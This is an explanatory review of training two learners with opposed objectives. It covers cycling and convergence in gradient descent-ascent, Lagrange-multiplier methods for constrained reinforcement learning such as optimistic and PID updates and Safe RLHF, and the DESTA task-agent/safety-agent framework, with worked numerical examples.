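# Training two AIs with opposed objectives: does rewarding one for expansion and another for restraint stabilise behaviour?

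## How two opposed learners are trained, and what stability means

Several machine learning methods train two systems together with conflicting goals. One earns reward for pushing outward, for example by getting past a defence or producing a more convincing fake, and the other earns reward for holding it back. Game-playing agents, image generators and attack testing for language models all use versions of this arrangement. If developers applied it to behaviour they worry about, rewarding one AI for expansion and another for restraint, would the joint behaviour settle at a sensible middle?

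In the simplest cases, opposed rewards can create a balance point, but ordinary training may not bring the two learners to it. They may circle it or spiral away from it unless something besides the opposition pulls them in. This section explains why, using a few concepts from reinforcement learning and game theory and one example small enough to work by hand. The *expanding side* is the learner whose reward grows as it pushes outward, and the *restraining side* is the learner whose reward grows as it limits the other.

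### Rewards, policies and gradient steps

Reinforcement learning trains a system by giving it a score, the *reward*, for the consequences of its actions. The *policy* is the system's rule for choosing actions, usually a neural network that gives each available action a probability. Designers specify the outcome they want and leave the behaviour to training (Ding, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning*). Training aims to increase the expected total reward over time, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ (at most 1) makes later rewards count for less.

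Training raises that total by *gradient steps*. The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the network's parameters increases expected reward fastest. The algorithm moves the parameters a short distance that way, collects new experience and repeats. In effect, each step makes an action more likely if it led to a better result than the policy usually gets from that situation, and less likely if it led to a worse one. When every action leads to the same result, the gradient is zero and learning stops.

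A second learner changes the problem, because each learner's expected reward now depends on both policies. *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017) describes a simulated runner that tries to reach a goal line and a simulated blocker that tries to stop it. If the runner gets through, it earns 1,000 points and the blocker loses 1,000. These rewards are reversed if the blocker holds the runner off and is still standing at the end. Any improvement in one learner makes the other's task harder.

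### Games and their balance points

Game theory calls a contest *zero-sum* when one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. The runner and blocker's game is close to zero-sum, but a blocker that stops the runner and then falls over scores 0 while the runner still loses 1,000. The game is therefore *general-sum*, meaning the rewards are not exact opposites and some outcomes can be better or worse for both players.

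An *equilibrium*, or Nash equilibrium, is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. An opponent can exploit any predictable pattern, so in equilibrium both players choose at random with equal odds. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions has an equilibrium if players may randomise. An equilibrium is not necessarily what the people who set the rewards want. If the blocker's body is much stronger than the runner's, the runner may never get through in equilibrium.

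Convergence guarantees are weaker in general-sum games. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) report in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that seven decades of work have produced no learning rule that is both practical to compute at each step and certain to reach an equilibrium in every game. They conjecture that none exists, given a standard assumption in complexity theory. Convergence has been proved only for special classes of games, including two-player zero-sum games. Pure opposition is therefore a favourable case for the theory, but the most obvious training method still fails in it.

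### The smallest example

Suppose one player chooses a number x to lower the product xy, and the other chooses a number y to raise it. The game is zero-sum, with the y-player loosely representing the expanding side and the x-player the restraining side. The only equilibrium is (0, 0), where neither player can change the product by moving alone because the other's number is 0. At any other point, at least one player faces a nonzero number and could shift the product in its favour without limit.

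Now train both by gradient steps. The slope of xy in the x direction is y, so the x-player subtracts a little of y from x. The slope in the y direction is x, so the y-player adds a little of x to y. With a step size of 0.1, and both players moving at once from the same old position, the rule is:

new x = x − 0.1y

new y = y + 0.1x

From (1, 1) the pair moves to (0.9, 1.1) and then to (0.79, 1.19), and the squared distance from the equilibrium goes from 2 to 2.02 to 2.0402. The same growth rate holds from any starting point (x, y), because the cross terms cancel when the two new values are squared and added, leaving 1.01(x² + y²). The distance therefore grows by a factor of √1.01 at every step, which is about 1.64 times in 100 steps and about 145 times in 1,000. The pair circles the origin roughly once every 63 steps. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*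 (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) proves that for a general step size η the squared distance grows by a factor of 1 + η² at each step, so smaller steps slow the outward spiral but don't stop it.

One lap shows what goes wrong. At the start y is positive, which pushes x down towards its equilibrium value of 0. But y rises as x falls and peaks when x reaches 0, so x continues into negative values. The y-player's gradient is x, so y does not change at that moment and starts to fall only once x is negative. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, found the same overshoot in an image-generator setup reduced to one parameter per network.

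The simultaneous rule has a second fault besides rotation, which is that it pushes the players outward. With infinitely small steps, they would trace a perfect circle. Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019), in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*, point out that each real step follows the circle's tangent and so lands slightly outside the circle.

*Alternating* updates stop the drift. The x-player moves first and the y-player responds to the new x, so (1, 1) goes to (0.9, 1.09). Bailey and colleagues show that this kind of turn-taking conserves a quantity, much as a frictionless pendulum conserves energy. In this example the quantity is x² + y² − 0.1xy, which equals 1.9 at both points and at every later one, so the distance from the equilibrium stays between about 1.345 and 1.414. The players now follow a closed loop instead of a spiral. They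 are *cycling*, which means they keep moving around the equilibrium without settling on it. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) notes that practitioners mostly use alternating updates when they train image generators.

Reaching the middle takes something more. One remedy that Gidel and colleagues analyse is *extrapolation*. The players work out where a simultaneous step would put them, go back, and then take the real step using the gradients from that look-ahead point. From (1, 1) the look-ahead point is (0.9, 1.1) and the real step lands on (0.89, 1.09). The squared distance now shrinks by a factor of 0.9901, and after 100 steps the pair is at 61 per cent of its original distance. (Optimistic updates are a cheaper relative that reuses the previous gradient.)

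The extrapolated step in this game is identical to an ordinary simultaneous step in which each player is also penalised slightly for the size of its own number, by 0.05x² for one and 0.05y² for the other. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) explains this match by splitting the forces in any game of this type into a part that acts like descent on a single shared function, which can come to rest, and a part that only rotates. The xy game has only the rotating part, so the opposition makes the learners circle, and they settle only if the designer builds a pull toward rest into their objectives or update rules.

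### Averages that settle and policies that do not

Much of the older theory makes zero-sum training sound safer than it is, because it concerns averages. *Average-iterate convergence* means that the mean of all the policies seen in training approaches an equilibrium, while *last-iterate convergence* means that the learner's current policy does.

In the xy game, the average of y can converge while y itself keeps cycling. Each step changes x by −0.1 times the current y, so the average of y over t steps equals the starting x minus the current x, divided by 0.1t. Under alternating updates x stays on its loop, and that difference never exceeds about 2.4. After 1,000 steps the average of y is therefore below 0.025 and approaching zero, while y still swings between roughly −1.38 and 1.38. Under simultaneous updates the difference grows exponentially, so the average diverges too. Moskovitz, O'Donoghue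 and colleagues (2023), in *ReLOAD*, state that plain gradient steps converge on average in this game, but when x and y are unbounded that is true only if the players take turns.

Most games of interest do have bounds, since probabilities must stay between 0 and 1. In these games, if they are zero-sum, the players' average strategies approach equilibrium whenever both players use a *no-regret* rule, one that in the long run does about as well per round as the best fixed choice in hindsight. *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) recounts this long-known result. Turn-taking also helps here. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (Nan, Iyengar and colleagues, 2025) proves that when the equilibrium gives every action some probability, the average's error falls in proportion to 1/T over T rounds, compared with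 the usual guarantee of 1/√T for simultaneous steps.

The time average of the players' policies converges in games like matching pennies, but developers deploy the last network. The usual measure of how far a pair of policies is from equilibrium is the *exploitability gap*, the total the players could gain if each switched to its best reply to the other's current policy. It is zero only at an equilibrium. Savcı (2026), in *GARIP*, ran plain gradient self-play, in which learners improve against copies of themselves or partners trained at the same time, on matching pennies for 5,000 steps. The final policies had a gap of 1.998, where 2 is the worst possible, and each player showed the same face almost every time.

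A developer also can't easily deploy the average policy instead. Tables of probabilities are easy to average, but *The Harder Path* (Fiegel, Menard and colleagues, 2025) notes that there is no clear way to average policies represented by neural networks. It also proves that last-iterate convergence, meaning convergence of the current policy, is slower than convergence of the average when each player sees only its own payoffs. Over T rounds, the error of the average can fall like T^(−1/2), while the error of the current policy can fall no faster than about T^(−1/4). Halving the error therefore takes four times as many rounds for the average and at least about sixteen times as many for the current policy. The current policy converges more slowly because, as one player nears its equilibrium mix, the other player's actions all start to earn about the same, which leaves that player with less signal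 to learn from.

Results are better when players get richer feedback. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) gives a general method for converting the averages of one learning process into the current policies of another. When each player learns the payoff that each of its actions would have given, the method reaches a last-iterate error proportional to 1/T after T rounds. These results apply to games with a payoff table and are only a guide for large neural networks.

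### Four things called stability

Opposed training lacks the usual gauge of progress. In ordinary training a falling loss means improvement. With two learners, Letcher and colleagues note, no single objective exists to track: a rising reward may mean that a learner got better or that its opponent got worse. Claims that a pair is "stable" therefore rest on different evidence, and they can mean any of four things:

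1. The learning settles: the current policies stop changing, ideally at an equilibrium.
2. The behaviour stays within bounds, whether or not it keeps moving.
3. Neither side dominates: each still wins often enough to go on learning, and the joint behaviour reflects both objectives.
4. The result holds against a *fresh opponent*, one that someone trains only after freezing the agent.

The xy game shows that the first three meanings of stability are distinct. When the players update in turn, x and y stay within bounds but never settle. When they update simultaneously, x and y spiral outward without bound, yet neither player dominates, because the product xy changes sign every quarter turn and so each player is ahead about half the time.

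Something similar happens in realistic training. Moskovitz and colleagues trained a simulated walker to walk while keeping its height below a limit. An automatically adjusted penalty acted as the restraining side. The learning curves looked steady when averaged over several runs, but a single run swung between walking normally, which ignored the height limit, and lying on the ground, which ignored the goal of walking. The swings stayed within bounds, but a developer who stopped training at an arbitrary moment would get one behaviour or the other.

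A pair's behaviour can also stop changing because one side has won. Moskovitz and colleagues found that when the height limit was close to its highest or lowest possible value, one reward dominated and the solution closely matched what an agent would do under that reward alone. The training schedule can also cause domination. When Bansal and colleagues always paired each agent with the newest version of its opponent, one agent pulled ahead early and the other never recovered. Pairing agents with randomly chosen older versions gave steadier training. If a learner loses every contest whatever it does, its gradient vanishes. This failure, known as disengagement, produces a flat line on a training chart that looks just like convergence.

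Testing the fourth sense of stability requires a separate experiment. Freezing one agent turns the game into an ordinary single-agent problem for the other, and *Approximate exploitability* (2020) uses standard reinforcement learning to train an opponent against the frozen policy. The amount of training the opponent needs also matters, because a weakness that takes longer to find is less serious in practice.

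Savcı ran this test on the board game Connect Four. A single network played both colours, so neither side could become stronger than the other. Even so, a new opponent beat the frozen policy from plain self-play in 79 per cent of games. Adding a pull towards the policy's running average cut the figure to 43 per cent.

A policy that settles can still be exploitable. In Savcı's tests on random payoff tables, a method that pulls the policy towards a fixed reference settled between the reference and the equilibrium, with an exploitability gap of 0.12 to 0.14. Pulling the policy towards its own running average instead reduced the gap to below 0.01. But when Savcı made this pull too strong in larger games, the policy and its average converged on each other too early and stopped changing, leaving a gap of around 0.1.

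Opposed learners do not always cycle. On Animal Shogi, a small relative of Japanese chess, the fresh opponent's win rate against plain self-play fell from 52 to 28 per cent as self-play training went on, and the added pull made the agents weaker. So whether a pair needs outside help depends on the game, not just on the rewards being opposed.

The fresh-opponent test gives only a lower bound on how beatable an agent is, as *VGC-Bench* (2025) points out, because a better-trained opponent might have exploited it more. The test can also overrate passive agents. Savcı warns that in some games a policy looks hard to exploit simply because it avoids engaging. This is a real risk with the restraining agent, which may pass the test while doing nothing useful.

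## A reward maximiser against a penalty that rises with each violation

The simplest restraining side is a single number. Suppose a robot earns reward for reaching goals, and its designers want to keep collisions below some limit. One method subtracts a penalty from the reward for every collision, raising the penalty while collisions exceed the limit and lowering it while they stay below. The robot's policy is the expanding side, and the penalty per collision, a *Lagrange multiplier* written λ (lambda), is the restraining side.

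Because one side is so simple, much of the behaviour follows from a few lines of algebra. The policy and the penalty cycle around each other, as the two players in the xy game do, and most research on this method since 2020 has focused on ways to stop this cycling.

### A limit turned into a price

The formal setting is the *constrained Markov decision process*. In an ordinary Markov decision process, an agent in some state picks an action, collects a reward and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. The constrained version adds a second score, the *cost*, and a limit d on its expected total. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected reward R among those whose expected cost C is at most d.

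The limit applies to an expected total, so a policy can exceed it on a bad run and still comply. An ordinary Markov decision process always has a best policy that takes one fixed action in each state, but under a limit the best policy may have to randomise, only sometimes taking the action that earns more reward but adds more to that total.

To train such a policy, developers combine the two scores into one function, the *Lagrangian*:

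L = R − λ(C − d), with λ never below 0

Training adjusts the policy to raise L and adjusts λ to lower it, so this is a zero-sum game. If a policy breaks the limit, raising λ can lower L without bound. If a policy keeps the limit, L is lowest at λ = 0, where it equals R. The policy with the best worst case is therefore the one with the highest reward within the limit, which is what the designers wanted.

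The gradient step for the multiplier, with step size η, is:

new λ = λ + η(C − d), or 0 if that is negative

The policy, meanwhile, trains on an ordinary reward from which λ times the cost has been subtracted.

This restraining side is far from being an agent. In *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out that the policy affects what happens in the environment, while the multiplier only changes the payoff. The multiplier applies the same penalty rate in every situation, and it doesn't penalise harm that the cost function leaves out. But it has one advantage over the simulated blocker, which could lose every contest and stop learning. The multiplier's gradient is the overshoot, so the penalty rate keeps rising for as long as the policy exceeds the limit.

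### A cap of one half

Suppose an agent chooses a level of activity a between 0 and 1. Activity a earns a reward of a, and the cap on activity is 0.5. The Lagrangian is a − λ(a − 0.5). When the price is below 1, more activity pays, and when it is above 1, less does. The equilibrium is a = 0.5 and λ = 1. With a step size of 0.1, the updates are:

new a = a + 0.1(1 − λ)

new λ = λ + 0.1(a − 0.5)

Now write x for a − 0.5 and y for λ − 1. The updates become new x = x − 0.1y and new y = y + 0.1x, which is exactly the rule from the xy game. (The policy is now the x-player and the restraining side the y-player, the reverse of the earlier labels, but the arithmetic is the same.)

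Activity starts at 0.8 and the penalty at 1. Activity is above the cap, so the penalty rises to 1.03 and then 1.06, and activity begins to fall. By the time activity is down to 0.5, the penalty has reached about 1.32. Because the penalty is still above 1, activity keeps falling, to about 0.15, before the penalty drops below 1 and activity starts to recover. Each cycle is wider than the last, and by the end of the second, activity is swinging all the way between 0 and 1.

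The multiplier causes trouble because it is a running total of past violations. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting cycle. After a long spell of violations, the multiplier is large and keeps suppressing the behaviour even once the policy is back within the limit. It is small after a long spell of compliance, so the penalty is too weak to keep the policy within the limit.

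Fixing the penalty weight λ at its correct value of 1 would not keep activity at the cap. The Lagrangian in this example would then equal 0.5 whatever the activity, so the agent would have no reason to choose 0.5 over 0 or 1. The penalty pushes activity back towards the cap only when λ moves above or below 1. Moskovitz and colleagues use the term "scalarisation fallacy" for the belief that a fixed weight is enough.

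Not every problem of this kind cycles. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, build on a 1988 analysis that treats the policy and its multiplier as an oscillator, like a weight on a spring. The friction comes from curvature in the reward and the cost. The cap example has none, and with very small steps its equation of motion is

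x″ + x = 0

where each prime marks a rate of change over training time. This is a frictionless spring. If activity had diminishing returns, say a reward of a − a²/2, the equation would be x″ + x′ + x = 0, and the pair would settle without help. Constrained Markov decision processes are an awkward case because reward and cost are both simple sums over how often the agent takes each action in each state. In those terms there is no curvature and so no friction.

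### Optimistic updates

The simulated walker that alternated between walking and lying down was in this kind of loop. Moskovitz and colleagues designed ReLOAD (Reinforcement Learning with Optimistic Ascent-Descent) in 2023 to stop such loops.

ReLOAD replaces each gradient with an *optimistic* one, twice the current gradient minus the previous one, which assumes the gradient will change by the same amount again. Suppose activity has just fallen from 0.7 to 0.6 under a cap of 0.5. The ordinary rule raises the penalty because activity is still 0.1 above the cap. The optimistic rule computes 2 × 0.1 − 0.2 = 0 and leaves the penalty unchanged. The policy also responds earlier. If the penalty has risen from 1.1 to 1.2, the policy's gradient has gone from −0.1 to −0.2, and the optimistic version is −0.3.

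This bends the path inward because of the geometry of the xy game. The ordinary step is always a quarter turn from the line running from the centre to the players' position. The change in the gradient since the last step is a quarter turn from that last step. Two quarter turns make a half turn, so the correction points almost straight back to the centre. With a step size of 0.1, the correction pulls the players in by about 1 per cent of their distance from the centre at each step, while the ordinary step pushes them out by about 0.5 per cent. The players close in about as fast as they did with extrapolation, which needs two gradients per step.

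Moskovitz and colleagues prove that making only the multiplier optimistic, while leaving the policy's training algorithm alone, does not work in general. Their counterexample is the xy game, which diverges at every step size when both players move at once and only one is optimistic. The divergence is very slow, though. With a step size of 0.1, the distance grows by about 5 per cent in 1,000 steps.

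That result depends on the players moving at the same time. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, prove that an optimistic multiplier is enough when the players take turns, the objective is convex and the constraints are linear equalities with a unique solution. The xy game meets these conditions when the players take turns, and with a step size of 0.1 the distance shrinks by about 0.5 per cent a step, as fast as with two optimistic players.

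The proof also shows where the stability comes from. For equality constraints, optimistic steps for the multiplier produce the same policies as ordinary steps on an *augmented Lagrangian*, which adds a penalty proportional to the square of the violation. The curvature of this penalty supplies the damping that the original game lacked.

For "at most d" limits, Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien prove convergence only when training starts near a solution. The policy must also take just one gradient step for each update of the multiplier. If it takes several, as is common in reinforcement learning, the equivalence fails after the first step.

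### How ReLOAD performed

Optimism is harder to apply to neural networks than to a payoff table. Each gradient comes from a fresh batch of experience, so the current and previous gradients differ partly because the data differ. ReLOAD therefore keeps a copy of the previous value network, which estimates future reward, and runs the previous and current networks on the same batch.

Moskovitz and colleagues first tested ReLOAD on a two-state problem that closely matches the cap example, in which one action earns reward and the agent may take it at most half the time. The ordinary method kept circling the equilibrium, while ReLOAD settled on it. Averaging the policies also worked, but only when they were tables of probabilities.

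In a game called Catch, the agent moves a paddle to catch a falling ball, and a limit allows it only about one trip per episode to the left side of the screen. With the ordinary method, the agent alternated between catching the ball but staying too long on the left and ignoring balls that fell there. The multiplier was high after the first behaviour and low after the second. With ReLOAD, the agent learned to wait on the right until the last moment, then cross to catch the ball.

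The main test used five simulated control tasks, chosen because standard agents oscillate on them. The score was task reward minus a penalty for exceeding the limit. At the end of training, ReLOAD had a higher average score than every alternative, including the ordinary multiplier and a multiplier fixed at the average value learned in earlier runs. The fixed multiplier's poor result is what one would expect from the scalarisation fallacy. Under the height limit, ReLOAD's walker moved forward on its knees, which satisfied both objectives. In another task, a robot arm had to keep its tip on a target while meeting a constraint on its speed. The ordinary method either stopped the arm at the target or swung it in circles, while ReLOAD kept the tip in place and the arm moving quickly.

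These results favour optimism, but the tasks were chosen because they have the problem that optimism solves. The convergence proof covers only the formulation in which the algorithm directly adjusts how often each action occurs in each state, and the researchers acknowledge that they have no comparable theory for neural network policies.

### When the limit is extreme

Moskovitz and colleagues also ran ReLOAD on an existing benchmark, where it did at least as well as other methods on nearly every task. They found that the benchmark's limits were extreme and had been chosen in a way that avoided oscillation. Extreme limits have this effect because one objective takes over, as with the walker.

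If the cap in the activity example is 0, any activity is a violation, so the penalty rate can rise but never fall. Starting from full activity and a penalty rate of 1, simultaneous updates with a step size of 0.1 bring activity to 0 in about 16 steps, when the penalty rate is about 2. Both then stay constant, because a penalty rate above 1 gives the policy no reason to resume activity, and without activity there is no violation to raise the rate.

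In a larger problem, the cost may never reach exactly zero. The multiplier then keeps rising until the cost term outweighs the task reward so heavily that the policy in effect ignores its task. If the limit is instead set at the highest possible cost, the policy can't exceed it, so the multiplier falls to zero and the policy pursues reward alone.

A developer who sees smooth curves from this kind of training should therefore check whether the limit is strict enough to affect the model's behaviour but still allows it to do the task.

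Much of the theory rules out the extreme case by assumption. Ding and colleagues assume that at least one policy stays within the limit by some margin. They then show that the equilibrium penalty weight is at most the reward this policy gives up, divided by its margin. This bound loosens as the margin shrinks and disappears when the margin reaches zero.

### The multiplier as a controller

Stooke and colleagues used control engineering to analyse the same oscillation. The ordinary multiplier is an *integral* controller, meaning that it responds only to accumulated error. When badly tuned, such a controller overshoots and swings back. In their training runs, cost and multiplier rose and fell a quarter of a cycle apart, which is typical of this problem.

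Their remedy was the standard one in industry, a PID controller, which adds a *proportional* and a *derivative* term to the integral one:

λ = K_P × (current overshoot) + K_I × (accumulated overshoot) + K_D × (latest rise in cost)

As before, λ is 0 if the total is negative. Each K value sets the strength of its term. The proportional term drops as soon as the violation shrinks, even if the accumulated total is high. In the cap example with K_I = 1, it changes x″ + x = 0 to x″ + K_P x′ + x = 0, so it acts as friction. The derivative term raises λ when the cost is rising, which can happen before the policy reaches the limit.

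The controller was tested in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks where robots must reach goals while avoiding hazards. The ordinary multiplier oscillated or overshot in most environments. On a hard task with a four-legged robot, adding the proportional term damped the oscillations at all four limits on violations tested and kept reward high.

Making the multiplier respond faster also reduced the oscillations in cost, and when Stooke and colleagues raised K_I far enough they disappeared, but reward fell. The multiplier was jumping between extremes from one update to the next, so the policy spent many updates learning only to avoid cost. The proportional term kept the multiplier fairly steady, so the policy could keep learning its task at every update. Adding the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot and slowed the robot's approach to the limit.

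Any such scheme needs tuning, which is a practical weakness. If a designer multiplies all rewards by 10, the correct penalty weight also rises tenfold, and a controller that worked before now adjusts it too slowly. Stooke and colleagues dealt with this by rescaling the constraint gradient to the same size as the reward gradient. Learning was then almost identical across a hundredfold range of reward scales.

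Standard optimisers with momentum, which keep moving in the direction of recent steps, are not an adequate replacement for the controller. Sohrabi and colleagues compared several methods for updating the multipliers in a classification problem, after searching for the best settings for each. Only their variant of the controller, with proportional and integral terms, reached the correct multipliers.

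The control and game-theory approaches are closely related. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien note that optimism on the multiplier is a form of proportional-integral control, in which the size of the correction acts as K_P. A larger correction damps the swings more, but too large a value makes the problem badly scaled and can slow learning. The best value depends on the solution, which developers don't know in advance, so they still have to tune the value.

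### Guarantees for the policy that developers deploy

The older convergence results for constrained problems apply to a *mixture policy*, where the developer stores every policy from training and draws one at random for each use. In the cap example, the mixture could average 0.5 even if one draw gave 0.8 and another 0.15. The guarantee covers only the average over draws, so it is of little use if a single bad policy can do damage.

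Guarantees for the final policy require something extra to make the updates settle. In 2023, Ding and colleagues proved such guarantees for two methods that update the policy and the multiplier at the same pace. One is an optimistic method, and the other uses *regularisation*, here a bonus for randomness in the policy and a small penalty on the size of the multiplier.

Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, penalise only the multiplier. Their result covers continuous actions, such as motor forces, and several limits at once. They assume "gradient domination", which roughly means that the policy can't get stuck at a poor solution where the gradient is near zero. They also prove convergence for a policy that trains with random noise and runs without it, which suits applications where behaviour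 must be repeatable.

Regularisation moves the equilibrium. With a penalty of 0.025λ² on its size, the multiplier λ in the cap example stops rising when the overshoot equals 0.05λ. The multiplier still has to be 1 to hold the policy in place, so activity settles at 0.55, permanently 10 per cent above the agent's cap of 0.5. A designer can compensate by setting the cap at 0.45. Ding and colleagues make the general point that a suitably stricter limit in training can produce a final policy that does not violate the real limit.

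The augmented Lagrangian avoids this bias because its squared penalty vanishes when the policy is exactly at the limit. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, alternate between training the policy almost to completion at a fixed multiplier and updating the multiplier. When the policy is comfortably within the limit, it trains on reward alone. Otherwise, the weight on the constraint grows with the shortfall. They prove that the final policy comes within any chosen error of the best one, but under their bound, halving the error can take 64 times as many gradient evaluations. They also assume that every state has some chance of being the starting state, which would rule out a robot that always starts from its charging dock.

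On a small test problem, the new method and two earlier regularised methods converged without noticeable oscillation, while ReLOAD oscillated rapidly before converging. When a simple parametric policy replaced the table, ReLOAD performed poorly, and an ordinary multiplier combined with a popular policy-training algorithm did about as well as the new method, despite having no guarantee. On larger control tasks, the new method performed about as well as established ones. So far, the proofs have done more to make the final policy easier to trust in small problems than to improve performance in large ones.

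Later in 2026 the same group removed the assumption about starting states in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Their method regularises both sides and updates the policy once for each update of the multiplier, which is close to what practitioners already do. Halving the error now takes about 11 times the computation if training starts from a policy that is nearly optimal for the initial multiplier, and about 32 times if it doesn't. If the policy trains almost to completion before each change in the multiplier, the figure is about 4. These figures are upper bounds for problems small enough to put in a table. The group has a similar bound for a simple class of parametric policies, but that bound requires features that represent the problem very accurately.

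### Helpfulness at a price

Researchers now train language models with multipliers too. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien cite Safe RLHF, by Dai and colleagues, as an example of constrained training for safety. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Safe RLHF collects separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, using the first to train a reward model and the second to train a cost model. A multiplier adjusts the weight of the penalty for harm as the language model learns.

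Unlike a fixed trade-off between the two scores, this method doesn't require developers to guess the right penalty weight in advance. But it still has the weaknesses of a restraining side that is only a number. The limit applies to average cost over many prompts, so the model can meet it while giving a few very harmful answers if most of the others are harmless. And the multiplier responds only to harm that the cost model detects, even as the language model changes during training.

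## A task agent and a safety agent that share control

In *DESTA* (Mguni, Islam and colleagues, 2023), a second learning agent can intervene to prevent harm, whereas a multiplier just increases the penalty for it. The *Task Agent*, the expanding side, pursues only the task reward, while the *Safety Agent*, the restraining side, tries only to prevent safety violations. One agent controls the system at a time.

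DESTA comes close to literally rewarding one AI for expansion and another for restraint, but the two objectives are not opposites. Its convergence proofs apply only when the Task Agent has stopped learning. Later researchers have proved convergence while both agents learn, mainly by making the safety agent's goal independent of what the task agent does.

### How control changes hands

Each time step has four stages:

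1. The Task Agent's policy proposes an action.
2. The Safety Agent's policy proposes an alternative.
3. A third policy, which also belongs to the Safety Agent, takes both proposals as input and either lets the Task Agent's action through or overrides it.
4. The chosen action goes to the environment, which returns a task reward R and a safety cost L.

If s is the situation and a is the action that went to the environment, the rewards are:

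Task Agent: R(s, a)

Safety Agent: −L(s, a), minus a fixed fee c if it overrode

The Task Agent collects the task reward even on steps when the Safety Agent is in control. The Safety Agent gains nothing when the task goes badly. The game is therefore general-sum, and an action that is safe and earns a high task reward is good for both agents.

The Safety Agent's policy is also deterministic, while the Task Agent explores by acting partly at random. An override therefore changes the action and turns off random exploration.

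With DESTA, developers can add a Safety Agent to a finished policy or train it together with the Task Agent from the start.

### What the fee does

One of the test problems, Shortest Safe Route, is a network of one-way paths to a goal. The shortest path crosses an unsafe zone, where each node has a 50 per cent chance of imposing a penalty of 100, so the expected loss at each node is 50. The penalty for an override is 5.

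Suppose the Task Agent proposes a step onto one of these nodes and a safe alternative exists. The Safety Agent receives −50 on average if it allows the step and −5 if it overrides, so it does better by overriding. More generally, if the step brings the 100-point penalty with probability p and overriding brings a penalty of c, the Safety Agent does better by overriding when 100p is greater than c. When c is 5, it should override at any risk above 5 per cent.

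If c were 0, the Safety Agent would override the Task Agent for the slightest reduction in risk. Where there was no risk, its reward would be the same whether or not it took control, so nothing would discourage it from steering all the time. Because it gets no reward for reaching the goal, the pair might never get there.

With a fee above 50, say 60, the Safety Agent would allow the step, because −50 is better than −60. It might still override if a path crossed two unsafe nodes with no exit between them, because the expected loss would be 100 and a single override at the fork would lose only 60. (These sums ignore discounting.) The Safety Agent therefore has a reason to act before the Task Agent commits to a dangerous route.

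One weakness of the fee is that it doesn't depend on how much an override harms the task. A one-step detour and a detour that makes the goal unreachable both incur the same fee, c. The designer also has to choose c by hand. Mguni and colleagues used 5 for the route problem, 0.5 for a simulated moon landing and 0.1 for a frozen lake. Unlike a Lagrange multiplier, the fee isn't tied to a limit on violations, so a designer who wants such a limit has to find the right fee by trial and error.

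### The route, the lander and the lake

Mguni and colleagues built DESTA on a standard algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), and trained both agents together in three environments. The baselines included SAC alone, two other standard algorithms (PPO and TRPO) with and without a Lagrange multiplier, and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which restricts each policy update to keep expected cost within a limit.

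In Shortest Safe Route, the agent gains 100 points for reaching the goal and loses 5 for each step. The best safe route scores 70. Over five training runs with different random seeds, DESTA learned this route faster than any baseline, while other methods went through the unsafe zone.

This is weaker evidence for a second agent than it looks. No route can earn as much as 100, so the shortcut gains less than 30 over the safe route and carries an expected penalty of at least 50. A single agent with the full penalty subtracted from its reward would also do best on the safe route. Mguni and colleagues subtracted a scaled version of the penalty from the reward of the three standard algorithms, so the failures may reflect the scaling or slow learning, and they don't show that one agent can't balance the two goals.

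In Lunar Lander, a spacecraft has to land between two flags, and drifting too far to either side counts as a violation. DESTA had the highest score and the lowest safety cost of the methods tested, again over five seeds. It also had the lowest cost per step during training, which matters if the agent trains on real equipment.

Frozen Lake is a grid with a goal worth 100, and each visit to a dangerous square has a safety cost of 10. The agent receives the goal reward only 70 per cent of the time, which makes the task signal noisy. DESTA solved the problem faster than the baselines and with the lowest safety cost. A map of overrides during 1,000 training episodes shows that the Safety Agent was selective, as the fee is meant to ensure, with many overrides near the start, where a step down leads to danger and a step right does not.

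DESTA also worked when added to an already trained policy. Mguni and colleagues added a Safety Agent to a SAC policy that had learned the route problem without regard to safety, and the pair solved the problem safely.

These test problems are all small, and the comparisons don't isolate the effect of having two objectives. Mguni and colleagues attribute some of DESTA's precision to the fact that the Safety Agent doesn't explore randomly.

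### Proofs with one side held still

DESTA's main theorem shows that repeating a calculation produces estimates that converge to the best result the Safety Agent can achieve. For each situation, the calculation compares the Safety Agent's expected future reward from overriding the Task Agent now with that from letting it act, and keeps the higher value. The estimates converge because each repetition multiplies the remaining error by at most the discount factor.

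The theorem holds for any Task Agent policy, but only if that policy stays fixed, so the Safety Agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem. Two further theorems extend the result to learning from experience and to simple approximations of the value function. The printed algorithm updates only the Safety Agent's two policies. The proofs therefore support adding a Safety Agent to a Task Agent that has finished learning. They don't rule out cycling when both agents learn, and both were learning in the three main experiments.

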